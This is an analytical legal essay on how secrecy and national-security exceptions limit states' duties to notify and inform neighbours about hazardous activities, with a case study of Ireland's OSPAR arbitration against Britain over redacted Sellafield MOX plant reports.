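# Industrial secrecy and national security exceptions to duties to inform other states of transboundary risk

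## The duty to inform other states of a dangerous activity

International law allows a state to run dangerous industries on its own territory if it takes care to keep the danger from crossing the border. As part of that care, the state must find out what a hazardous activity could do to other states, warn them, and discuss with them how to reduce the risk. Many of the rules that impose this duty also let the state withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security. Industrial secrets are commercially valuable technical or business facts that domestic law protects from disclosure. These exceptions conflict with the duty to inform because a state often cannot explain an installation's dangers without revealing how it works.

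The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, traces the duty to warn to the Corfu Channel case of 1949. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held that Albania had a duty to warn them, based on "elementary considerations of humanity". The same reasoning applies fairly easily to factories. A government cannot evacuate a town or close a water intake in response to a danger it does not know about, and compensation often fails to restore what an accident destroyed.

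The Commission wrote nineteen draft articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities (the "prevention articles"). They cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm to another state through their physical consequences, which leaves open whether they cover AI models. Significant harm is more than detectable harm but need not be "serious" or "substantial". Risk includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster. It depends on what a properly informed observer would have seen, so the articles still apply if a government underestimates the danger. The "state of origin" is the state on whose territory, or under whose control, the activity takes place. A "state likely to be affected" is any state that the activity may significantly harm, whether or not it borders the state of origin.

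### The sequence of duties

Suppose a company wants to make a pesticide at a riverside site ten kilometres upstream of a border. The process produces a toxic intermediate, which the company will store in tanks. A fire could release the chemical into the air and, through the firefighters' water, into the river. A similar case occurred in 1986, when pollution from the Swiss firm Sandoz ran down the Rhine. The Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry with due diligence.

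Before the state of origin licenses the plant, article 7 requires an assessment of the harm it could do abroad. The company normally writes the assessment to the state's guidelines, and the state is responsible for the conclusions. The Commission left the contents to domestic law, except that the assessment must evaluate possible cross-border harm to people, property and the environment.

If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, article 8 obliges the state of origin to notify its neighbour in good time and to hand over the assessment with the "available technical and all other relevant information" behind it. By this the Commission means both the raw data and the analysis from which the state of origin drew its conclusion. For the plant, that would include tank inventories and calculations of how a toxic cloud spreads, and a summary would not be enough. But the state of origin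 only has to share "available" information, meaning what somebody has produced in connection with the activity. If the government never asked the company to model a tank fire, it has no model to send. After notifying its neighbour, the state of origin must wait up to six months for a reply before deciding on the licence.

Either state may then request consultations under article 9. Both must seek acceptable preventive measures in good faith, and they must not treat the talks as a formality after the decision has been made. The neighbour cannot veto the plant. If the talks fail, the state of origin may license it, but must still take the neighbour's interests into account.

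Under article 11, a state that has received no notification but has reasonable grounds to fear harm may ask the state of origin to apply article 8, and it must document its grounds. If the state of origin still thinks it has no duty to notify, it must give a documented explanation. If the neighbour is not satisfied, the two states consult. During the consultations, the state of origin must, if asked, introduce feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. The Commission wanted the requesting state to have more than a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". This is fair to the state of origin, but it puts the burden of documentation first on the state that knows less. For example, a neighbour that has heard only rumours of a pesticide plant may struggle to identify the chemical involved.

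Once the activity is under way, article 12 requires both states to exchange all available information relevant to preventing harm. This exchange can continue after the activity ends, as with nuclear waste. Article 13 requires the states to inform the public likely to be affected, on both sides of the border, and to find out its views. In an emergency such as a fire, article 17 requires the state of origin to notify its neighbour without delay, by the fastest means it has, and to pass on all relevant and available information.

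### Which of these duties bind states

The prevention articles are not a treaty, although the Commission recommended that the UN General Assembly turn them into one. The Assembly considered the question every three years from 2007 to 2022 without settling it. According to the UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), the Assembly's legal committee proposed a resolution that year that merely "commends once again" the articles to governments. The resolution invited further comments on a possible convention and scheduled the next discussion for the eighty-second session, which opens in 2027.

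Governments disagree about how far the Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm reflect existing law. According to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 18th meeting* (2023), Egypt said the duty to prevent such harm was now an established customary rule and favoured a binding convention. Mexico and El Salvador also wanted a binding instrument, and Sierra Leone's delegate mentioned the image of the committee as a graveyard for the Commission's products. Iran regarded the articles as mostly proposals for new law, but it accepted that the principles of notification and information were undisputed and expected disagreement over how to apply them. In *U.S. Remarks at a Meeting of the Sixth Committee*, Bigge (2022) said the United States considered the articles "non-binding standards" and opposed making them the basis of a global treaty.

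A duty can bind states without a treaty if it belongs to customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated the prevention of significant environmental harm as custom and the assessment of environmental risk as a general requirement. It was more guarded about notification, saying that due diligence, the standard of care that prevention demands, "sometimes" includes a duty to notify and consult. That duty arises only if a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and notification and consultation are necessary to work out the right preventive measures. The Court also said that the existence of such a risk must be determined objectively, so the state of origin's own opinion cannot settle the question.

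An advisory opinion does not itself bind states. The General Assembly backed this one in May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. UN Geneva's *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026) lists the United States and Russia among the eight. The vote was about climate duties as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence of what states think about notification.

Disputes over rivers provide better evidence. Tignino's *Prior Notification and Water Rights* finds that states generally accept a duty to notify others on the same river of plans that may do them significant harm. The American Society of International Law reports that in 2022, in a case between Chile and Bolivia over the river Silala, the Court confirmed that custom requires a state to notify and consult the others on the river about any planned activity that poses a risk of significant harm to them.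 But the Court found no state practice to support Chile's argument that article 11 of the UN Watercourses Convention, a wider duty to exchange information about planned measures, was also custom. The International Water Law Project's *Preliminary Reflections on the ICJ Decision* (2022) describes this finding as new in the Court's case law.

Pemmaraju (2023), the former Special Rapporteur who steered the prevention articles through the Commission, reads the case law more generously. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* treats as custom the duty of due diligence, the requirement of prior authorisation based on a risk assessment, and the duty to inform, consult and negotiate in good faith. He is hardly neutral, but the Court's decisions largely support his view on assessment, notification and consultation.

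The more detailed procedural rules have less legal support. The Court's 2025 account of the customary duty does not include a six-month pause or a documented explanation for refusing to notify, and the Commission itself attributed the provision on informing the public to "new trends in international law". These rules are probably best read as proposals. The same is probably true of much of the continuing exchange of information under article 12, given what the Court decided about the Watercourses Convention. But a state that learns of a new and significant danger while the plant is running could hardly claim that due diligence allowed it to stay silent. Emergency notification has stronger support, since the Commission could cite several treaties that already require it.

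The secrecy exception, article 14, belongs to the same non-binding text as the duties it limits, and the Court mentioned no exception for secrets in its 2025 account of notification. To justify withholding information, a state bound by the customary duty to notify would therefore have to argue that the exception is also customary law, or that due diligence allows for it.

Two judgments that Pemmaraju recounts show that the duty to notify can depend on whether an activity risks significant transboundary harm, and that breaching the duty may have little consequence. In 2015 the Court found that Nicaragua's dredging of the San Juan River posed no such risk, so Nicaragua did not have to notify or consult Costa Rica. In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, Uruguay had authorised mills on a river it shares with Argentina without first informing Argentina, although a 1975 treaty required it to. The Court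 found that Uruguay had breached its duty to inform but not its duty to prevent harm, and Argentina received only a declaration of the procedural breach.

The Espoo Convention makes much of the sequence binding on the states that have joined it. Governments adopted it in 1991 under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and later amendments made it possible for UN members outside that region to join. The consolidated text, UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), lists the activities it covers, among them nuclear power stations, large dams and "integrated chemical installations". If a listed project is likely to cause significant adverse impact across a border, the state of origin must notify the affected state no later than it informs its own public. It must then supply an impact assessment with nine prescribed elements, consult the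 affected state, take due account of the results, and send its final decision with reasons. If the two states cannot agree whether significant impact is likely, either may put the question to a commission of three experts, whose opinion is advisory. The Convention leaves in place national laws that protect industrial and commercial secrecy or national security.

### What the neighbour needs and what the operator would hide

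The pesticide plant would probably fall under the Espoo Convention if both states were parties. The assessment would then have to describe the plant, estimate its impact and set out the safeguards. It would also have to disclose the predictive methods, the assumptions behind them and the gaps in knowledge. A neighbour that wants to check the estimate will ask for more detail, and some of its requests will meet resistance.

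| Information | Why the neighbour wants it | Why the operator objects |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and maximum quantity of each chemical in the tanks | To calculate the largest possible cloud or spill and prepare hospitals | The intermediates give away the production route, and the quantities give away output |
| Temperatures, pressures and catalysts | To judge how likely a runaway reaction is | These are the recipe |
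| Positions of tanks, valves and alarms | To see whether a fire could spread from tank to tank | A saboteur could use the plan |
| Accidents and near misses at the company's other plants | To test the claimed probability of an accident | They invite lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Customers and prices | It has no safety reason to ask | Competitors would profit |

The customer list can stay secret without endangering anyone. The accident records are embarrassing for the company, but that does not make them an industrial secret, and a careful government would not accept that label. The first three rows are harder because the information the neighbour needs to judge how bad a fire could be would also show a rival how to make the product, or an attacker where to strike. In the third row, the government may also have its own security reason for siding with the company.

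As a compromise, the state of origin could withhold the quantities and reaction conditions and disclose only the result, such as the highest concentration of the chemical that could reach the nearest town across the border. The neighbour could use that number to plan an evacuation but could not check it without the withheld details. It would have to trust a calculation made by the company seeking the licence and endorsed by a government that wants the plant built. Whether this disclosure is enough depends on what the secrecy exception allows and who may examine the claim that a fact is secret.

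## What the secrecy exceptions say

Article 14, the secrecy exception in the prevention articles, lets the state of origin withhold information that is "vital" to its own national security or to keeping industrial secrets safe, as well as information "concerning intellectual property". A state that withholds information still has a residual duty to work in good faith with the state likely to be affected and give it "as much information as possible under the circumstances".

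In its commentary on the article, the International Law Commission called this "a narrow exception". That description is fair for the security ground but poor for the commercial grounds, because a state needs much less justification to protect a company's information than to protect its army's.

### The grounds for withholding

Information is not "vital" to national security if disclosing it would merely embarrass a government or help an adversary a little. The pesticide plant's accident record would not qualify, but a plan of its valves and alarms might if saboteurs could use it to cause a national disaster.

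Article 14 also protects only the security of the state of origin, so that state could not withhold information solely because disclosure would harm an ally. The state likely to be affected has no security exception, although article 12 obliges both states to exchange information. The commentary on article 14 does not explain this omission. It could matter if, for example, the state likely to be affected had to reveal a military camp downwind of a hazardous plant to explain who was at risk.

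The security ground applies widely because the articles cover military activities. In its comments in the United Nations' *International liability for injurious consequences* (2000), the Netherlands assumed that they did not. But Pemmaraju told the International Law Commission later that year that the articles would cover all activities that could cause transboundary harm, including military ones, as long as international law permitted them. A navy that stores missile fuel near a border would therefore fall under the duty to notify, and its government would have to rely on article 14 to keep the details secret.

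The word "vital" limits the exception much less for industrial secrets. The information has to be vital to keeping the secret, but the secret itself can be worth very little. Any fact that would let a rival work out even a minor recipe would pass this test. The commentary loosens the test further by exempting whatever "is considered an industrial secret", and the Commission added that domestic law normally determines what that is. It reasoned that hazardous activities are likely to involve sophisticated technology, some of which domestic law already protects. The state of origin can therefore widen the exception by widening its own trade secret law. The main obstacle is the requirement of good faith, which would be easier to apply to a law passed to hide one plant than to a law that is simply broad.

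The intellectual property ground has no threshold, because the article uses "concerning" there and "vital to" for the other two grounds. Taken literally, it covers almost any technical document, including a copyrighted impact assessment or a published patent. Neither copyright nor a published patent is a reason for secrecy, because copyright restricts copying a text but does not stop a government from telling its neighbour the facts in it, and anyone can read a published patent. The commentary uses a narrower phrase, "information protected by intellectual property rights", which is probably closer to what the Commission meant.

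But in the commentary, the Commission treats industrial secrets as part of intellectual property rights and explains that it used both terms to give "sufficient coverage". If every industrial secret also concerns intellectual property, a state can withhold it without showing that withholding it is vital to anything. This reading is hard to reconcile with a narrow exception. It would also make the words about industrial secrets redundant, which lawyers usually try to avoid when they interpret a text. A more sensible reading limits the intellectual property ground to cases where disclosure would damage a right, for example by revealing an invention that the company has not yet patented.

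Article 14 allows a government to withhold information but does not require it to, so the government may decide that its neighbour's safety matters more than a company's secret. Because the article does not oblige the neighbour to keep what it receives confidential, a cautious government will probably want a separate promise of confidentiality before disclosing anything sensitive.

### What the state of origin still owes

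The International Law Commission gave some minimum content to the residual duty to provide "as much information as possible". This includes, for example, a general description of the risk and the type and extent of harm to which the other state may be exposed. The description should give some indication of how likely an accident is. The Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) explains that states need to know both the possible harmful effects and their probability to evaluate a risk.

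For the pesticide plant, the state of origin might disclose that a tank fire could release a gas that damages the lungs, that dangerous concentrations could travel fifteen kilometres, and that it expects such a fire less than once in ten thousand years. It could withhold the names of the chemicals. The neighbour could use this information to plan an evacuation, if the state of origin has done its calculations honestly and well.

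The Commission offered this minimum only as an example, and the state of origin will often owe more. If the catalysts are secret but the positions of the tanks are not, the neighbour should receive the positions. The state can black out the secret parts of a document and hand over the rest. The Commission explained that "under the circumstances" refers to "the conditions invoked for withholding the information", so the reason for secrecy limits how much the state may withhold. For example, a government that withholds the site plan for fear of sabotage would need a separate reason to withhold the accident record.

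This only works if the government names its reason, and article 14 does not expressly require this. Article 11 requires a documented explanation from a state that refuses to notify, so the Commission clearly knew how to write such a duty. Good faith probably requires the state of origin to say at least which ground it relies on, since the neighbour otherwise cannot tell whether it has received as much information as possible. A duty to prove that the ground is justified is much harder to derive from the article.

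Secrecy does not excuse a state from revealing that a risk exists. The commentary presents article 14 as an exception to the duties to provide information under articles 8 (notification), 12 (continuing exchange) and 13 (information to the public). The commentary does not mention the duties to assess the risk, to consult, or to explain a refusal to notify. The article's wording also supports this conclusion, because a state cannot describe a risk to its neighbour in general terms while concealing that the risk exists.

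The public has a weaker position than its government. Article 14 allows states to withhold information that article 13 would otherwise require them to give the public, but the state of origin owes the residual duty only to the other state. It could therefore brief the neighbouring government in confidence and tell the public there very little. The Commission accepted in its commentary on article 13 that confidentiality may limit public participation in the assessment.

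### How the wording changed

The clause comes from a draft article on international watercourses that the International Law Commission had in 1988, headed "Data and information vital to national defence or security" (International Law Commission, 1988). The article later became part of the UN Watercourses Convention. Julio Barboza, Pemmaraju's predecessor as Special Rapporteur, used it as the basis for a clause on hazardous activities. His *Ninth Report on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (Barboza, 1993) quoted the Commission's explanation that the watercourses article balanced one state's need for confidentiality against the other's need to know about possible adverse effects. Barboza's clause also covered industrial secrets because, he argued, they can have considerable economic value.

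Barboza's other model was the UN Environment Programme's draft principles on shared natural resources. Under those principles, a state whose laws prevented it from passing on information still had to cooperate with the other state "with the aim of finding a satisfactory solution". Barboza's less demanding clause dropped the aim of satisfying both sides and required the state only to cooperate in good faith in providing "any information that it is able to provide, depending on the circumstances".

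When the Commission debated the clause, some members saw that states could use it to evade the whole system of prevention. The International Law Commission (1993) recorded proposals to define "national security" and "industrial secrets" narrowly, to strengthen the second half of the clause, and to add a reference to good-neighbourliness. It also recorded a warning that the exception would increase inequality between states. The exception might let the state of origin decide what to transmit, or even whether to transmit anything, and a neighbour that expected to receive nothing might not ask.

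The Commission acted on only some of this. By 1996 the second half required "as much information as can be provided under the circumstances", and the Commission had added to the commentary the phrase "narrow exception" and examples of what a state must still share. These changes partly answer the warning about discretion. But the Commission never supplied the definitions, and it left industrial secrets to domestic law, which is nearly the opposite of defining them narrowly.

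Of the five governments that had sent comments by April 2000, only two addressed the clause. France agreed that states should not have to reveal certain information but found the term "industrial secrets" too restrictive. It wanted the clause to cover information vital to national security "or protected by intellectual property rights". The Netherlands wanted the articles to clarify the position of the companies that run hazardous activities. It argued that since the clause protected companies, they should also have obligations, including a duty to report their activities to their own government. According to the United Nations compilation, no government in this first round asked for a narrower exception.

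In July 2000 Pemmaraju added the words "or concerning intellectual property", probably in response to a comment from France. France had proposed replacing industrial secrets with information protected by intellectual property rights. The Commission kept industrial secrets and added intellectual property as a second commercial ground, with the looser word "concerning", so the exception became broader than France had proposed.

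The final text of 2001 made one more change to the second half, from "as can be provided" to "as possible". This is slightly stronger, because "can be provided" is easier to read as whatever the government's own rules allow. The commentary became weaker, however. In 1996 it said the clause "relies on" good-faith cooperation, while in 2001 it said the clause "essentially encourages and relies on" it, even though the clause uses the word "shall". The drafting widened what a state may withhold and only modestly strengthened what it must still provide.

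### Emergencies

Article 17 requires the state of origin to notify its neighbour of an emergency without delay and to supply "all relevant and available information". The commentary on article 14 lists the duties to which the exception applies, and article 17 is not among them. If the Commission meant that list to be complete, a state is not allowed to withhold industrial secrets or security information once an emergency has begun.

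The drafting history makes the omission less conclusive. The draft articles of the 1990s had no provision on emergencies, and the Netherlands objected to the gap. The 1996 commentary tied the exception to notification, exchange of information and information to the public, and the 2001 commentary lists the same three duties with new article numbers. Pemmaraju added an emergency article in July 2000, but that version required only notice of the emergency, so the state had little to withhold. The duty to supply information came later. The Commission may have kept the old list without considering whether the new duty belonged on it.

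However, the International Law Commission had time to notice. By its own account, it adopted the articles on 11 May 2001 and the commentaries between 30 July and 3 August. It had also revised the same paragraph of the commentary to add intellectual property.

A state that wanted to keep a secret during an emergency would rely on article 14, which allows it to withhold "data and information" without referring to any particular article. Its neighbour would reply that article 17 requires "all" relevant information, that a narrow exception should not be extended beyond the duties the Commission listed, and that an emergency leaves no time to argue about trade secrets. The neighbour has the better argument, especially as the duty to warn rests on considerations of humanity, but a government could dispute this in good faith. Even if the exception did apply, the residual duty would require more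 disclosure in an emergency than before one, because "as much as possible" depends on the circumstances.

Suppose tanks at a pesticide plant catch fire. Before the fire, the state of origin could withhold the name of a toxic intermediate as an industrial secret. Now it must disclose the name because doctors across the border need it to choose a treatment, but it may be too late for their hospitals to order the antidote.

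Article 16 offers a partial remedy. It requires the state of origin to prepare contingency plans, in cooperation with the state likely to be affected "where appropriate". In the Commission's 2000 discussion of the article, one view was that this phrase gave states an escape clause that was "both dangerous and useless". The commentary does not list article 16 as subject to the secrecy exception, but the article does not expressly require the state of origin to share technical information. A sensible plan would settle which facts the two governments will release in an emergency, and would perhaps leave them in a sealed file with the neighbour's poison control centre.

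### Who decides, and how other treaties handle secrecy

Some treaties have secrecy exceptions that let a state decide for itself whether they apply. Lawyers call these exceptions self-judging clauses, and they usually include the phrase "it considers". Under article XXI(a) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, no member has to supply information whose disclosure "it considers" contrary to its essential security interests. Article 346(1)(a) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) gives EU members almost the same right.

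Article 14 has no self-judging phrase, so whether information is vital to national security is an objective question. The neighbour may dispute the state of origin's answer and a court may rule on it. But it is hard to find a court or other body with the power to rule. Under article 19 of the prevention articles, if two states cannot agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either may require an impartial fact-finding commission. Both must consider its report in good faith, but the report does not bind them. The Netherlands thought an earlier version of this provision weak and pointed to the Watercourses Convention, whose fact-finding commission has far wider powers. In practice, a state of origin may be nearly as free to withhold a document under article 14 as it would be under a self-judging clause.

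Judges have done little to clarify the secrecy exceptions. In a 2013 report to the UN General Assembly, the secretariat found only five decisions in which anyone had invoked the prevention articles. Those decisions concerned issues such as risk assessment, consultation and due diligence.

The UNECE treaties instead refer to national law. Article 2(8) of the Espoo Convention preserves national laws and "accepted legal practices" that protect information if supplying it would be "prejudicial" to industrial and commercial secrecy or national security. Article 8 of the 1992 Water Convention, on transboundary rivers and lakes, preserves national and supranational rules protecting information related to the same subjects, expressly including intellectual property. Barboza quoted a similar clause from the 1992 convention on industrial accidents that also covers personal data.

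| Clause | Who decides | Threshold | What the state must still share | Whether it owes reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention articles, article 14 | Not stated; domestic law normally defines industrial secrets | "Vital" for security and industrial secrets, none for intellectual property | As much as possible, including a general description of the risk and the type and extent of harm | No express duty, but good faith suggests naming the ground |
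| Watercourses Convention, article 31 | Not stated | "Vital" to national defence or security; no ground for industrial secrets | As much as possible, with good-faith cooperation | No express duty, but good faith suggests naming the ground |
| Espoo Convention, article 2(8) | The state, through its laws and accepted legal practices | Disclosure would be "prejudicial" to secrecy or security | Whatever national rules leave unprotected; no residual duty | None in the clause, though the state needs a national rule to rely on |
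| Water Convention, article 8 | The state, through its legal system and supranational rules such as EU law | The information relates to secrecy, intellectual property or security | Whatever those rules leave unprotected; no residual duty | None in the clause, though the state needs a rule to rely on |
| GATT, article XXI(a) | The state: "it considers" | Contrary to its essential security interests | No residual duty | None in the clause |
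| TFEU, article 346(1)(a) | The state: "it considers" | Contrary to the essential interests of its security | No residual duty | None in the clause |

The Commission cited the Espoo and Water Conventions as providing "similar protection" for industrial and commercial secrets. They protect the same sort of information, but a state that withholds it under either clause has no residual duty. The neighbour must rely on the rest of the treaty, such as the required contents of an Espoo assessment, and argue that national secrecy law does not cover those contents. The reference to national law has one advantage for the neighbour, which is that an official who refuses to hand over a document should be able to point to a rule that existed before the request. Under the GATT clause, the government's own opinion is enough, subject to any good-faith check a court may apply.

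The Watercourses Convention is the most favourable to the neighbouring state, because article 31 does not allow the state of origin to withhold the pesticide plant's secret if it is purely commercial. But article 31 is broader than article 14 in one respect: it begins "Nothing in the present Convention", so it also applies to the Convention's emergency duties. A state could theoretically rely on it during a chemical spill to withhold the name of a pesticide ingredient, but it would have to explain why that name was vital to national defence. Some other treaties list facts that a state may never withhold, but none of the six clauses does.

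A secrecy clause normally excuses a state only from duties under the treaty that contains it. If both states have joined the Espoo Convention and the Watercourses Convention, the state of origin may be allowed to leave the chemical's name out of the Espoo assessment but still have to disclose it to its neighbour under the Watercourses Convention. Under Article 18, the prevention articles likewise do not affect a state's other obligations. A state that wants to withhold information therefore needs an exception to every duty to disclose it.

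A state that has joined none of the environmental treaties would need an exception in customary law to withhold information. These clauses give some support to a customary exception for national security, since all six cover it, although they differ on the threshold and on who decides. The case for industrial secrets is weaker, because the two river treaties differ on this point and the GATT and TFEU clauses concern only security. The frequency of such clauses can also count against a customary exception, since governments may have added them because they doubted they could otherwise withhold the information.

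## Ireland's request for the redacted Sellafield reports

Between 1999 and 2003, Ireland tried to obtain figures that the British government had removed from two consultants' reports on a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the English coast of the Irish Sea. Britain argued that the figures were commercially confidential. Ireland took the dispute to arbitration and lost. Two of the three arbitrators found that the treaty Ireland relied on did not cover this kind of information, so Britain did not need a secrecy exception, and the tribunal did not decide whether the figures were confidential.

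### The plant and the missing figures

British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which the British government owned, finished building the plant in 1996, according to the arbitral award, *Dispute Concerning Access to Information Under Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2003). BNFL intended to use it to blend plutonium oxide and uranium oxide into pellets of mixed oxide (MOX) fuel for nuclear reactors. The nearest point in Ireland was 184 kilometres away. The European Commission reviewed Britain's plan for the plant's radioactive waste and concluded in 1997 that normal operation would expose people in other member states to a negligible dose of radiation.

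In its written case, Ireland (2002) accepted, based on the limited information it had, that the MOX plant's own discharges would be relatively low. But the plant would use plutonium from THORP, a neighbouring plant that reprocesses spent fuel and discharges much more radioactive waste. Ireland feared that the new plant would lead to more reprocessing at THORP. No British reactor used MOX fuel, so ships would have to carry all the plant's fuel abroad, and Ireland expected them to pass through the Irish Sea.

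European nuclear law allowed Britain to approve the plant only if its economic, social or other benefits justified the harm to health. The government therefore commissioned two independent reports on whether the plant would make money, from PA Consulting Group in 1997 and Arthur D. Little in 2001. PA put the plant's net value at £230 million on average, and Arthur D. Little put it at between £199 million and £216 million. Neither report counted the cost of construction, which Arthur D. Little estimated at about £470 million, because BNFL had already spent it. Britain published both reports with figures blacked out, and in October 2001 ministers relied on the second one to approve the plant.

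Ireland sorted the missing figures into fourteen categories. Britain gave its most detailed reasons for withholding them in a letter of September 2001. The table groups the categories and adds what Ireland could have learned from each about the risk to the sea.

| Withheld figures | Britain's commercial reason | Possible bearing on the Irish Sea |
|---|---|---|
| Annual capacity, maximum throughput, time needed to reach capacity | Customers could demand low prices if BNFL had capacity to fill, and rivals could go after orders it could not yet meet | Higher output means more waste and probably more reprocessing at THORP |
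| Sales volumes, expected demand, firm contracts, chances of higher sales and of large contracts | Rivals could win sales that BNFL had forecast but not secured | How much fuel the plant would really make |
| Price of the fuel | Customers could hold BNFL to the price it had assumed | Very little |
| Number of transports and the arrangements for them | The number of voyages could show rivals BNFL's pattern of supply | How often ships would carry plutonium or MOX fuel past Ireland |
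| Share of the plutonium already on site | None in the letter | How much more would have to come from reprocessing or by ship |
| Life span of the plant | None in the letter | How many years the discharges would last |
| Number of employees | None in the letter | Hardly any |

By Ireland's count, Britain had claimed confidentiality for only four of the fourteen categories. That looks low, since the letter also covered forecast sales, plant capacity and start dates. But Britain gave no specific reason for several categories, including the number of employees.

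Ireland wanted the figures to check the economic case itself. It also wanted to know whether BNFL had budgeted properly for safety, security and accidents, and whether the United Kingdom was meeting its duties to protect the sea. The United Kingdom replied in its written case that the reports contained no figures on the cost of meeting safety standards, and that Ireland could have seen this from the published versions. This removes one of Ireland's reasons for asking, but not its reasons for wanting the figures on output and shipping.

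### What article 9 requires

Ireland based its claim on the OSPAR Convention, a 1992 treaty that protects the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic. Unlike a duty to notify a neighbour, article 9 requires a state to respond only when somebody asks. Under article 9(1), states must ensure that their authorities are required to make information available to "any natural or legal person" who makes a reasonable request. The person need not prove an interest, and the authorities must answer within two months. Britain took five months to refuse Ireland's May 2000 request under the Convention.

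Article 9(2) defines the information that people may ask for. It covers any available information on three subjects:

- the state of the maritime area;
- "activities or measures adversely affecting or likely to affect it";
- activities or measures that states have introduced in accordance with the Convention.

Article 9(3), the secrecy exception, preserves states' right to refuse a request on any of seven grounds, in accordance with their national law and "applicable international regulations". Article 9(3)(d) covers "commercial and industrial confidentiality, including intellectual property", and other grounds protect national defence and public security. Under article 9(4), a state that refuses a request must give its reasons, but it has no residual duty like the one in article 14 of the prevention articles.

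Britain relied only on the commercial ground, which is slightly surprising because PA had also recommended withholding information whose release would breach security requirements on the quantities, locations and movements of plutonium.

Britain had three defences, each of which mattered only if the previous one failed. It argued first that article 9(1) only required it to have a suitable law on access to information, which it had. Its second defence was that the missing figures fell outside article 9(2), and its third was that article 9(3)(d) allowed it to withhold them.

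Ireland objected that the second and third defences contradicted each other. It argued that Britain could not claim both that the figures were so central to making MOX fuel that disclosure would damage the business, and that they had too little to do with making MOX fuel to fall under article 9(2). The objection is not quite right, because the price of the fuel could be vital to BNFL's profits and still have no bearing on the sea. It works better for output, which affects both profits and the sea.

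### How the arbitrators decided

Ireland appointed Gavan Griffith to the tribunal and Britain appointed Lord Mustill. Together they chose Michael Reisman as chairman. Before the hearing in October 2002, the tribunal allowed Ireland's independent lawyers to read the complete reports at the Permanent Court of Arbitration after they signed confidentiality undertakings. The lawyers could take notes but had to hand them in afterwards to be destroyed. The tribunal did not extend this access to Gordon MacKerron, the expert who had analysed the business case for Ireland, though it was willing to reconsider if his exclusion made the case hard to decide.

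During the hearing, the two governments agreed to concentrate on articles 9(1) and 9(2). If Britain lost on both, the tribunal would hold another hearing on confidentiality.

Britain lost on article 9(1) because Griffith and Mustill held that a state must disclose the information the article covers, and that having a law on the subject is not enough. They noted that article 9(3) refers to national legal systems, while the duty in article 9(1) has no such limit. A state is also responsible to other states for what its authorities do, so it cannot escape an international duty by assigning it to a domestic agency.

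Reisman disagreed in a separate declaration. He thought Ireland's reading ignored the words "ensure that their competent authorities are required to", which he took to mean that states only had to adjust their domestic law. He drew the same conclusion from the two-month deadline, because no international arbitration could finish in that time. He thought Ireland should have challenged the refusal in Britain, and that an international tribunal could only have examined whether British law met the treaty's standards. Ireland had not claimed that British law fell short. But Ireland had pointed out that English courts could not apply article 9, because Parliament had never made the Convention part of English law.

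Mustill sided with Reisman on article 9(2), and Ireland lost. The two arbitrators said the article was not a general freedom of information law. They judged the fourteen categories by their subject matter, without examining the figures in them, and found that none could plausibly count as information on the state of the maritime area.

Ireland had argued that the figures at least concerned an activity likely to harm the sea, since without the Arthur D. Little report there would be no discharges from the plant. The majority called this a theory of "inclusive causality", under which anything that helps an activity to happen becomes part of it, however remote the connection. They thought the drafters had rejected that theory by limiting the second category to activities with adverse effects. They added that Ireland had not shown that the redacted items were likely to harm the sea.

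This reasoning is hard to follow. The word "adversely" limits which activities count, not how closely information must be connected to them. A figure for annual output, for example, is clearly information about an activity that might pollute.

The majority therefore held that Ireland's complaint about Britain's use of the confidentiality ground "does not arise". The Permanent Court of Arbitration's award does not rule on whether the figures were confidential, or on Ireland's arguments that BNFL had no real competitors and that a government protecting its own company was protecting its own money. The tribunal dismissed the claims and split its costs equally between the two states.

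### Griffith's dissent and the majority's reply

Griffith objected first to the majority's choice of law. Ireland had relied on the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental information that also limits secrecy about emissions. Its definition of environmental information includes "cost-benefit and other economic analyses and assumptions used in environmental decision-making", which describes the two reports well. The majority refused to apply the convention because neither Ireland nor Britain had ratified it. They said that states are entitled to have tribunals apply only what they have agreed to.

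Griffith accepted that the Aarhus Convention did not bind the two states as a treaty. He thought it could still help to interpret article 9, because both states had signed it and Britain had repeatedly said it would ratify it. He also criticised the majority for ignoring a European directive that contained a similar definition and had entered into force in February 2003, five months before the award.

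The majority had good reason to be cautious about a treaty that neither side had ratified. Their silence on the directive is harder to defend, even though states had until 2005 to implement it. But the directive does not settle whether article 9(2) covered economic analyses. It was meant to "clarify" the older European definition, which closely resembles article 9(2), and Griffith inferred from this that such analyses had been covered all along. Britain had argued that the Aarhus wording was new. The decision to add economic analyses suggests that the old text did not clearly cover them.

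Griffith's second objection, to the majority's reading of article 9(2), is stronger. The majority had treated all three categories as information "on the state of the maritime area", although those words appear only in the first. He thought the tribunal should have asked whether each report as a whole concerned a potentially harmful activity, and then used the exceptions to decide whether sensitive parts could be withheld. In his view both reports concerned such an activity, because Britain could permit the discharges only if the plant's benefits outweighed the harm, and the economic figures were part of that comparison. He also placed the reports in the third category, since the Convention requires states to authorise or regulate such discharges.

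Griffith also disagreed with the majority about the burden of proof. The Convention obliges states to take precautions even without conclusive evidence of harm, so he concluded that Britain had to show that the plant was unlikely to damage the sea. He also said that the majority had cited no evidence for its finding and that the two governments had barely argued the point.

The majority answered that Ireland had concentrated on whether the reports were "environmental" information, a term that article 9 does not use, and had failed to establish an adverse effect. This criticism has some force, because Ireland had asked the tribunal to consider the reports as a whole, which left it without a separate argument for the figures most relevant to the sea. Britain also warned that a broad reading would permit "fishing expeditions". Since anyone can make a request under article 9, BNFL's competitors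 could have asked for the same figures, although article 9(3)(d) exists to deal with that problem.

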